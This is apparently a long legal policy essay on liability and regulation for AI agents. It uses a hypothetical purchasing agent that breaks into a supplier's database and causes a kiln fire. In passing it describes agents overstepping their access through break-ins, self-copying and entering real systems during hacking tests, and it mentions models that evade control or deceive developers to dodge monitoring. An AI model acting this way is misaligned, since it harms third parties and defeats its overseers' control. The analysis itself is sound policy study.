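The worker could sue for negligence, which requires showing that a defendant owed the worker reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. Negligence resembles a conduct rule because the court judges what somebody did, and it can apply the same test to each company. The furniture maker would argue that nobody expects purchasing software to affect a kiln. The software company would have a weaker defense because it let the agent log in to sites where its customer had no account.

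Courts often decide what was reasonable by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Suppose the company's agents cause 20 such injuries a year, or $8 million of harm. Blocking unfamiliar logins would cost $3 million a year and prevent 15 of the injuries, or $6 million of harm, so leaving out the block is negligent.

In a product liability claim, the worker would argue that the agent was defective because of its design or a lack of adequate warnings. This claim is the closest to regulating developers, although the court sets the standard after the accident. The worker need not have bought the agent, just as MacPherson did not need a contract with Buick. In the United States, the usual test for a defective design also weighs risks against benefits, so this claim would use much of the same evidence as the negligence claim. The developer could reply that its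 model was only a component and that the software company had added the ability to log in. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrongdoing, as when an employee injures somebody on the job and the employer has to pay. If a human buyer employed by the furniture maker had guessed the password and reset the kiln to speed up the order, the furniture maker would probably have to pay, however carefully it had supervised the buyer. The court applies a conduct rule to the agent but makes the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for, pay the damages. However, the doctrine normally requires an agent who can legally commit a wrong, which software cannot do.

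Strict liability requires no fault, so the worker would only have to prove that the agent caused the fire. American courts apply this rule mainly to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and they would probably not count buying timber as one.

Strict liability works like a charge on the activity, so it can reduce how much people use a risky product as well as make the product safer. Under negligence, a software company that installed the block would owe nothing for the five remaining injuries, and the workers would bear the $2 million loss. Under strict liability, the company would pay for those injuries too. It would still install the block, because $3 million plus $2 million is less than $8 million, but it would have to charge more for the agent. Some customers would then go back to buying their own oak.

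### Judging AI without asking what it intended

Some claims depend on what the defendant knew or meant. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, the senator could lose because nobody at the company knew about the statement and it makes little sense to ask what the chatbot believed.

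*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that because AI programs lack intentions, courts should apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant was thinking. Where necessary, courts would presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human's liability would depend on knowledge or recklessness, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had behaved reasonably. The general principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI, so a firm that used AI to perform a trustee's duties would owe its clients the same very high standard of care as a human trustee.

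The main argument is that the law considers a defendant's state of mind in order to protect people's liberty. For example, a journalist who could be ruined by an honest mistake may drop a true story, so the law protects free speech by protecting honest mistakes. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not frighten it.

The threat of lawsuits can make developers too cautious. A developer facing thousands of defamation claims might train its chatbot to refuse all questions about living politicians, and readers would lose accurate answers as well as false ones. Ayres and Balkin would limit this danger by requiring reasonable safeguards, such as testing and filters, rather than perfect accuracy. They compare the developer with the maker of a badly designed product, because a language model does not research a story as a journalist does.

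An early case suggests that developers can meet such a standard. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist who received the answer did not believe it and because the company had warned users about errors. Ayres and Balkin would give the warnings less weight, because a warning does not excuse careless design.

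Ayres and Balkin's approach would help the timber supplier if it sued over the break-in, since a court could presume that the agent meant to enter the database. They say that people who use AI should be liable for the harm when its risks materialise, much as principals are liable for their agents, which suggests that the furniture maker should pay. They would also hold designers liable for careless design, which seems more useful here because the software company can change the agent. Presuming intent is acceptable when the result is damages, but it would be much harder to justify imprisoning the furniture maker for an intention that only a machine could have had.

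Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer a list of factors to decide when courts should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. Neither proposal makes the AI a legal person. Ayres and Balkin place every duty on people and companies, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues would place some on the agent.

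### The computer driver

Driverless cars show how a court might apply an objective standard. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". A person injured by a driverless car could then sue its manufacturer for negligent driving. If the car failed to stop at a red light where a careful human would have stopped, the manufacturer would be liable even if nobody found the error in the code.

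That last point matters because most road accidents are minor. In a product liability case, experts may have to study the software and argue about alternative designs, which could easily cost more than replacing a bumper. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) would keep product liability for its traditional role but not make it the only remedy for everyday crashes.

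The standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but under this rule the company would still have to pay if one of them carelessly hit a cyclist. That seems fair, since a surgeon with an excellent record also has to pay for one careless operation, and a manufacturer whose cars drive well will face fewer claims.

The manufacturer would keep the defences that human drivers have, so a court could reduce the damages if the cyclist had also run a red light. Widen and Koopman would also protect a person who has to take over from the software. For a short period after the handover, a court could not blame that person for failing to prevent a crash. Without such a rule, the person could become what Koopman calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the machine's failure. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives the user-in-charge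 similar protection.

The proposal also has a constitutional advantage, because it could help the states keep their authority over how cars behave on their roads. They could lose much of that authority if American law treated driving software only as vehicle equipment, which the federal government regulates.

A court could likewise judge the purchasing agent by comparing it with a reasonable buyer. This method works less well where no human does a comparable job. For example, nobody can say how a reasonable person would hold ten million conversations at once, or what they would notice about the users.

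### Which AI did it?

All these claims assume that the worker can find out whose agent reset the kiln. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the AIs entered a default password and the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, the logs list an agent that nobody recognises, and every company blames the data or instructions it received.

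Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links each AI action to a human who can be held responsible for it, as banks do when they verify their customers' identities. "Thick" identification separates AIs into lasting units, each with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved.

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to hold both AI agents and the people behind them liable, because people often cannot predict or watch what their agents do. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse to hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the employee knew about the plan and could easily have prevented the deaths. They argue that a capable AI agent is often in the same position, and that a penalty that makes its goal harder to achieve will deter it.

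One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold money, make contracts and appear in court. An AI would need the A-corp's digital certificate to act for it, and every certificate would be traceable to a human owner. The A-corp would also own the computing power its AIs need, so paying large damages would leave the AIs with less of it. AI managers would therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt.

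Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan doubts whether legal personhood is necessary or sufficient. The law has given legal personality to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but each acts through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have a human owner, but the owner might know nothing about what the A-corp's AI managers had done.

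The A-corp also fails in the kiln case for more practical reasons. Like registration, a certificate doesn't stop an agent that breaks in. A purchasing agent created for a single order may have no long-term goal that losing computing power would frustrate. And if the A-corp owns only $5,000 of computing time, the worker can win and still not recover the other $395,000. For now, logs and registration seem more useful to the worker, because they help identify people or companies that may have money.

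### What victims can claim in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will soon give European victims a stronger claim against software companies. It replaces rules from 1985 and updates them for digital products, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. The directive's definition of a product now covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

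The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive to cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 instead of after 9 December, so the new rules include products that go on sale on the 9th. Older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Developers update their models so often that many older AI systems could come under the new rules fairly soon, though people will argue about which updates are substantial.

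Several of the directive's provisions suit AI better than the 1985 rules did. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a necessary security update, while it still controls the software. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter in cases about chatbots.

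The burned worker could use these rules against the software company, and perhaps against the model's developer as the maker of a component. The timber supplier could not, because only individuals can claim and because its loss would be financial, not an injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for financial agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but the directive doesn't cover money the agent loses. At JPMorgan, the customer bears such losses.

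Even the worker may have to wait in some countries, because a directive requires governments to change their laws, and until they do, a victim normally cannot use it against a private company. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

A second proposed European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission abandoned it in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own law. The incidents involving AI agents have revived the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member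 of the European Parliament who wants a new European approach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president disagree about bringing liability rules back. A Green member compared the issue to a phone charger exploding in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative.

Britain is relying on existing law. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, opened a consultation on a draft legal statement about liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. The statement would explain the law but could not change it. Reed and colleagues cite the draft when they discuss comparing an AI with a human agent. They warn that the comparison would not make the user pay for all the harm an AI causes, because responsibility for agents and machines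 depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took. The furniture maker could therefore have a good defence to the worker's claim.

In the United States, several state attorneys general have sued OpenAI on the public's behalf. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. Private plaintiffs have also sued, and Gervais and Nay apply their framework to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider.

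The states' cases concern both the chatbot's behaviour and the company's promises about it. The claim about promises may be easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with what the company knew, without deciding how a chatbot should reasonably talk to a suicidal teenager. Attorneys general can also sue over harm that individual families cannot afford to litigate.

### When regulation works better than lawsuits

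*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four general factors for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than the government does, because they can choose their own precautions. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Administrative cost, the fourth factor, favors liability because lawsuits cost money only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful firms too.

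| Shavell's condition | The agent that burned a worker | A frontier model that helps somebody start an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | Mostly the companies | Developers know the model, but governments may know more about pathogens |
| Whether the injurer can pay | Probably, at least with insurance | Almost certainly not |
| Whether it can escape a lawsuit | Possibly, if no log leads to the user | Probably, if nobody can connect the pathogen to the model |
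| Administrative cost | Lower for lawsuits, since many firms use agents and few agents cause fires | Modest for regulation, since only a few firms build such models |

The kiln case mostly favours liability. A regulator writing rules for every purchasing agent would probably never have thought of kilns, while the software company has to think about them if it expects to pay for fires. The epidemic favours regulation on every point except knowledge, because a regulator that understands models less well than their developers do may order the wrong precautions.

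Lawsuits work badly for some everyday harms. If a pricing agent overcharges a million people by $2 each, the total is $2 million, but nobody will sue over $2. A class action, in which one case covers many victims, can help only if somebody notices the overcharging.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. The regulator in the model doesn't know how risky each firm is, and some firms expect to escape lawsuits or be unable to pay in full. A minimum standard makes those firms take some care. Liability then gives an unusually risky firm a reason to do more than the minimum. For AI, this supports requiring developers to take a modest set of precautions while also letting them be sued for harm.

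### A firm that cannot pay for a catastrophe

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose an AI developer is worth $10 billion and runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm.

Expected harm = 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

Expected payment = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

The firm can lose no more than the $10 billion it owns, so it has a reason to take account of at most a tenth of the harm. Suppose a better security system would cost $300 million a year and halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But it would reduce the firm's expected payment by only $50 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it. Neither strict liability nor doubled damages would change that decision, because the firm would still have only $10 billion to pay with.

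The largest developers are worth much more than $10 billion, which narrows the gap. But much of that value comes from expected future sales, which could disappear after a disaster. Smaller firms and anyone running a copied model may have very little to lose. Owners and staff may also want to avoid causing deaths, whatever a court could make the company pay, but lawmakers cannot count on that.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Arbel and colleagues cite, has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. These awards might have to be very large. Suppose a firm's expected payment falls $900 million short of the expected harm, and the firm has a 10% chance each year of a smaller accident that causes $50 million of damage. A court would need to add $9 billion to the award, or 180 times the actual damage, because 10% of $9 billion is $900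 million. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, so such awards would probably not survive an appeal. A firm whose first serious accident was the catastrophe would also not have paid any extra damages beforehand.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could instead make the firm buy insurance, so that it pays for the risk before anything goes wrong. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year, plus the insurer's costs. The firm could afford that, even though it could never pay $100 billion. If the insurer halved the premium for a firm with the better security system, the firm would save $500 million by spending $300 million on that system.

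The firm would not buy this policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the coverage would be for damages it could not have paid anyway. The law would have to require the purchase, as Massachusetts required car owners to carry liability insurance from 1927.

Car insurers can set premiums because they see many crashes every year. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so the 1% in the example would be a guess, and a firm and its insurer could disagree about it by a factor of ten. If the insurer also can't see what precautions the firm takes, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same. Insurance may then make the firm less careful, because the firm no longer risks even its own $10 billion.

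No insurer is likely to cover $100 billion alone either. American nuclear power offers a partial model. Each plant carries private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators must contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Companies that may have to pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other's safety. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, but one of that size would cover less than a sixth of the harm in the example, and the public would bear the rest.

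Compulsory insurance therefore looks most promising for accidents like the kiln fire. Insurers would soon have claims to learn from, and an injured worker could collect even from a small software company. Insurance could help with catastrophes only if insurers had inspectors who understood frontier models, and those inspectors would do much the same work as a regulator's auditors.

### Shielding certified developers from lawsuits

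Some proposals offer developers protection from liability in exchange for accepting oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers choose supervision by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, somewhat like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. These bodies would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Victims could not sue a certified developer in tort when a customer misused its model, but civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

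The strongest argument for this exchange is that developers don't know what a court will consider reasonable. A jury that has just heard about a terrible crime may think any missing safeguard was careless. Certification would give developers a standard they could meet in advance. It could also require measures against problems that lawsuits handle poorly, such as attackers tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Ball would authorise several competing bodies so that they could try different methods, with protections to keep them from competing to offer the most lenient standard.

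Victims bear the cost of shielding certified developers from lawsuits. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud may have spent the money or be impossible to find, so the developer may be the only party able to pay. With a shield, victims could not sue the developer even if the certifying body had missed an obvious flaw. The 1966 vehicle safety act, by contrast, left manufacturers open to lawsuits even when their cars met every federal standard.

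Ball's shield would probably not affect the burned worker, because the furniture maker didn't misuse the agent. But in many cases, the main dispute could become whether the agent was misused or malfunctioned. If a user tells an agent to get the oak "whatever it takes" and the agent breaks in, the developer will call that misuse.

Ayres and Balkin suggest a narrower exchange for copyright, in which an AI company could claim fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying, such as filters that block output too similar to protected works. Courts can check whether a filter exists and roughly how well it works. They would find it much harder to check whether a developer had done enough to prevent an epidemic, and that uncertainty makes a broad shield risky.

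A legislature that wanted Ball's exchange could make insurance a condition of the certificate. Victims of misuse would then claim from the developer's insurer, up to a fixed limit, without having to prove the developer was careless. Developers' liability costs would be predictable, and the insurer could lose money if the certifying body was too lenient.

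## Adaptability: which rules survive rapid change

Officials and courts often have to apply rules to AI systems that did not exist when the rules were written. A rule's trigger (who must obey it) or its content (what they must do) may go out of date first. Enforcement can also fail, for example if inspectors come once a year and the system changes every month.

### How training-compute thresholds lost their grip

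SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No research showed that models above that threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the threshold was a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. It made most sense if a model's ability depended mainly on its training computation. At the time, roughly 99% of that computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text.

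In the month of the veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which gained much of its ability in other ways. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model also worked through problems before answering, and it did better on many tasks when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Other leading developers soon adopted the same approach.

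Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the American, European and British threshold regimes all ignored the computation a model uses when it runs. An ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These numbers are illustrative, but 10²⁴ is a tenth of even the EU's threshold.

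The same threshold can also cover too many models. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator could be reading reports on ordinary models while the law fails to cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking.

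SB 1047's drafters tried to deal with both problems, but in different versions of the bill. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* traces the changes. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That might have caught an efficient newcomer, but nobody released a model that large in 2024, so developers would have had nothing to compare theirs with. The final version dropped this test and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted cheap models, including any dangerous ones.

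Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, and whether a failed training run counts twice when the developer restarts it. Suppose a model above the threshold produces a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a powerful model below the threshold. Two states with the same statutory threshold could disagree about whether the new model is covered.

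Thresholds still have the advantage that a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. It can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen and add controls on models in use. That seems right, because even an imperfect threshold is an easy way to find most of the developers an official should talk to.

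*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a 2025 paper that models competition between large and small AI systems, predicts that the lead of very large models will shrink because extra computation brings diminishing gains. If it does, a spending trigger such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion would also miss many capable models.

### How current laws revise their thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) closes part of the gap by counting the computation used for reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). But neither clearly counts the computation a model uses to answer a question. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the EU's threshold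 probably doesn't capture what makes reasoning models capable, unless courts stretch the AI Act's wording quite far.

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by itself, through a delegated act. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, though from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. According to the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation.

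The EU's easier procedure had not produced a faster result by spring 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. Yet *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

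American courts no longer defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of AI could therefore lose in court. Congress could reduce that risk by expressly telling the agency to update the definition.

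### HB 1709 and the job advertisement

Use-based rules don't depend on how developers train models, but their triggers can go out of date too. HB 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025, defined a decision very broadly. If a furniture chain with 2,000 employees had advertised for a carpenter on social media, the bill could have covered the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement.

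On that reading, the chain would have needed a risk management plan and an impact assessment before it posted the vacancy. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same could have applied to an employer who used a language model to draft the job description, if the model changed the description meaningfully.

The definition made more sense for a system that makes one important decision, such as a program that scores loan applicants. General-purpose AI can help with dozens of small steps leading to a decision, so the bill would have covered more of a company's work each time an employee found another use for a chatbot. Judges might have rejected the more absurd results, but employers could not have known that in advance.

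The concern behind the bill was reasonable, since an algorithm that showed a job ad only to men would exclude women. A conduct rule against discrimination can address that harm without requiring paperwork from every large employer that advertises a job.

### The EU AI Act and agents with no single purpose

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before AI agents came into wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters service and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Whether the strictest duties apply often depends on the purpose the provider intended.

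Suppose the furniture maker's agent buys oak on Monday, a task that is not on the act's list of high-risk uses. On Tuesday the furniture maker asks it to shortlist applicants for a carpenter's job. Employment is on the list, but the software hasn't changed. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the provider can avoid the high-risk duties by consistently excluding such uses, but that removes much of the reason to buy a general-purpose agent. If the provider doesn't exclude them, the whole agent may count as high-risk, even when it is only buying timber.

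The duties themselves also suit agents badly. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state how the provider measured this. That works for image recognition, where a tester knows the right answers. But Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single decision is clearly correct.

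These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announced that the member states' governments gave final approval to a delay on 29 June. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as lifts and toys. The European Commission said the new timetable would help ensure that technical standards and other support were ready first.

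The delay gives companies time to prepare but doesn't change the act's reliance on intended purpose. By December 2027, more than six and a half years will have passed since the Commission proposed the act. Until then, an applicant whom an AI recruiter wrongly rejects will have to rely mainly on older laws, such as equality and data protection laws.

### Precise rules or open standards

Britain's Motor Car Act 1903 contained a precise rule, a speed limit of 20 miles an hour, and an open standard, a ban on reckless driving. Parliament later had to change the speed limit, but the ban on reckless driving applied to faster cars without amendment.

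*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for choosing between precise rules and open standards, which it calls principles, in regulating frontier AI. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that is unsure which precautions work best. One of the paper's sample rules would require developers to train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Developers have since relied more on other kinds of reinforcement learning, including the kind used to train o1. If a legislature had adopted that rule, developers would have had to keep using the older method whether or not it still made models safer.

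Most laws can mix principles with specific rules. Schuett and colleagues suggest that policymakers ask how specific each requirement should be allowed to get and who should supply the details. They recommend starting mainly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. The requirements could then become more precise as knowledge improves.

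This advice depends on seven assumptions. Four seem safe: the risks are poorly understood and change fast, many safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve those practices, and developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The other three are that regulators have limited expertise, that they are still better at judging a company's precautions than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

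A regulator with few experts may judge precautions badly too. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, so the staff would have no agreed number to compare a model with.

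Smaller companies are also less able to cope with uncertainty than frontier developers. Suppose the worker burned in the kiln fire sues the software company for failing to take reasonable care and wins in 2030. Other companies then learn they should have blocked their agents from logging in to unfamiliar sites, but they may have sold thousands of agents by then. The court's reasoning could still be useful for decades, as *MacPherson* has been since 1916. But standards that courts develop this way give little guidance until somebody has been hurt and has sued.

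A regulator could help by publishing a short list of precautions that normally count as reasonable care. It would have to update the list often. In the United States, 28 years passed between the first proposal for automatic restraints and compulsory airbags, which is a discouraging precedent.

SB 53 lists the subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover and leaves the details to the developer. The developer must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. Developers can therefore update the details as the technology changes, but they can also weaken their promises as long as they give a reason.

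### Whether conduct rules last longest

Advocates argue that conduct rules last because they describe harms rather than technology. A law against fraud still applies when the fraudster switches from letters to chatbots. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, like the FRONTIER Act's, refers to existing crimes such as murder and theft, so legislators did not have to predict how a model might steal.

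But the definition also includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, which has no obvious equivalent in ordinary criminal law. An employee who ignores the boss may be fired, but usually hasn't committed a crime. Earlier lawmakers also had no reason to address a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring. Developers must report such deception if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

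New abilities can also make a familiar harm much easier to cause. Some older laws on intimate images assumed that somebody had taken a real photograph. The law that delayed the EU's high-risk duties also bans AI systems that generate nude images of real people or edit the clothes out of photographs, starting in December 2026. The AI Act had no such ban when the EU adopted it in 2024.

Competition law may have a similar gap. Rival timber suppliers break the law if they agree to keep prices high. If each supplier's pricing agent learns by itself that rivals will match any price cut, prices could stay high without any agreement for a court to find.

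A conduct rule can also cover the right harm but be written for a different kind of actor. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 has survived decades of change in computing, but it focuses on access by a person and so fits AI agents badly, as Amazon's case against Perplexity showed.

Conduct rules probably last longer than computing thresholds, mainly because they contain fewer technical terms. The way they are enforced is likely to go out of date before their content does, since police and courts depend on somebody noticing a breach, and an AI agent can commit thousands before anyone complains. Legislators also tend to notice a gap in the rules only after there are victims. That delay may be tolerable when the harm is overpriced timber, but not when it is a new way to cause mass deaths.

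### When a system changes after approval

An agent can become more capable without anyone retraining its model. The software company might connect the oak-buying agent to a new tool, or the furniture maker might choose a setting that lets it work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute. Either change could help the agent get past a login page, even though the developer tested the same model.

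SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. A large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A series of updates that each seem minor could therefore add up to a very different model without a new report.

The EU's rule on changes of purpose, which can turn a user into a provider, has the opposite weakness. If courts read it broadly, the furniture maker could become the provider of a high-risk AI system just by asking its agent to shortlist carpenters.

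| Approach | What happens when the system changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct rule | The rule covers the changed system at once | A new danger that has not yet hurt anyone |
| EU high-risk duties | New duties may follow a substantial modification or a high-risk change of purpose | Gradual changes in how an agent behaves |
| SB 53 | The developer publishes a new report if it considers the change substantial | Small updates that add up, and tools that other firms attach |
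| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | The developer reports major new capabilities at regular intervals | Changes by firms below the spending threshold |

Another option is to supervise systems while they run. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI in use and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial production. A second assessor checked seven of the ratings and agreed with five. But the favourable ratings assume that the company cooperates and that users have limited technical skill. None of the methods was adequate against a highly capable state running its own system, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards.

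For an agent on a company's own servers, monitoring individual requests is better suited to frequent updates than a single approval before release, though it intrudes more on users' privacy than monitoring training does. A yearly audit could check whether the monitoring worked.

### What federal override does to experiment

States can try different rules, and other legislatures can copy those that work. Law firms writing about Illinois's AI safety law disagree about how much the states' rules differ. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California, New York and Illinois have together created a national standard in practice. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both views are partly right, because the three states use the same computing threshold but only Illinois requires yearly outside audits.

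The three states' shared threshold is easier for companies, but it means that all three are testing the same guess. New York's law originally covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Keeping that provision could have shown whether a law can cover capable models that are cheap to train. New York removed it in March 2026 and adopted California's wording, according to Maldonado.

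Legislators should learn more from Illinois's audits, which start in 2028 and will check whether companies follow their own frameworks, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Legislators could find out what the audits cost and whether they uncovered anything. They couldn't cleanly compare Illinois with California, because the same companies operate in both states and may improve their precautions everywhere. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, the Act's own audits would replace Illinois's before the state had learned much from them.

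Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. This would keep state definitions from diverging, and it could work well if the updates arrived on time. If they didn't, a federal override of state laws would prevent states from fixing an outdated definition themselves.

SB 53 contains a less drastic way to avoid duplicate rules. California can let developers meet the law's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict. If the federal rule later falls short of that standard, the state must withdraw its permission, and developers must again meet the SB 53 reporting requirements.

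## Dangers that arise before release, and what testing can catch

A conduct rule for deployed systems applies only once people outside the company can use the product. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and perhaps used it for months in its own work. The model can do harm at any of these stages, because developers now give models software tools, and sometimes internet access, during training and tests. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was working inside OpenAI, not for a customer.

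The objection is most serious for irreversible harm. A court can make a company pay for a burned worker's treatment, and a regulator can keep driverless cars off the freeway until their software improves. But neither can recall a released pathogen or recover every copy of a powerful model stolen from its developer. The developer might never have intended to release that model.

### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

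Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Developers use them before release to find out how good a model is at hacking.

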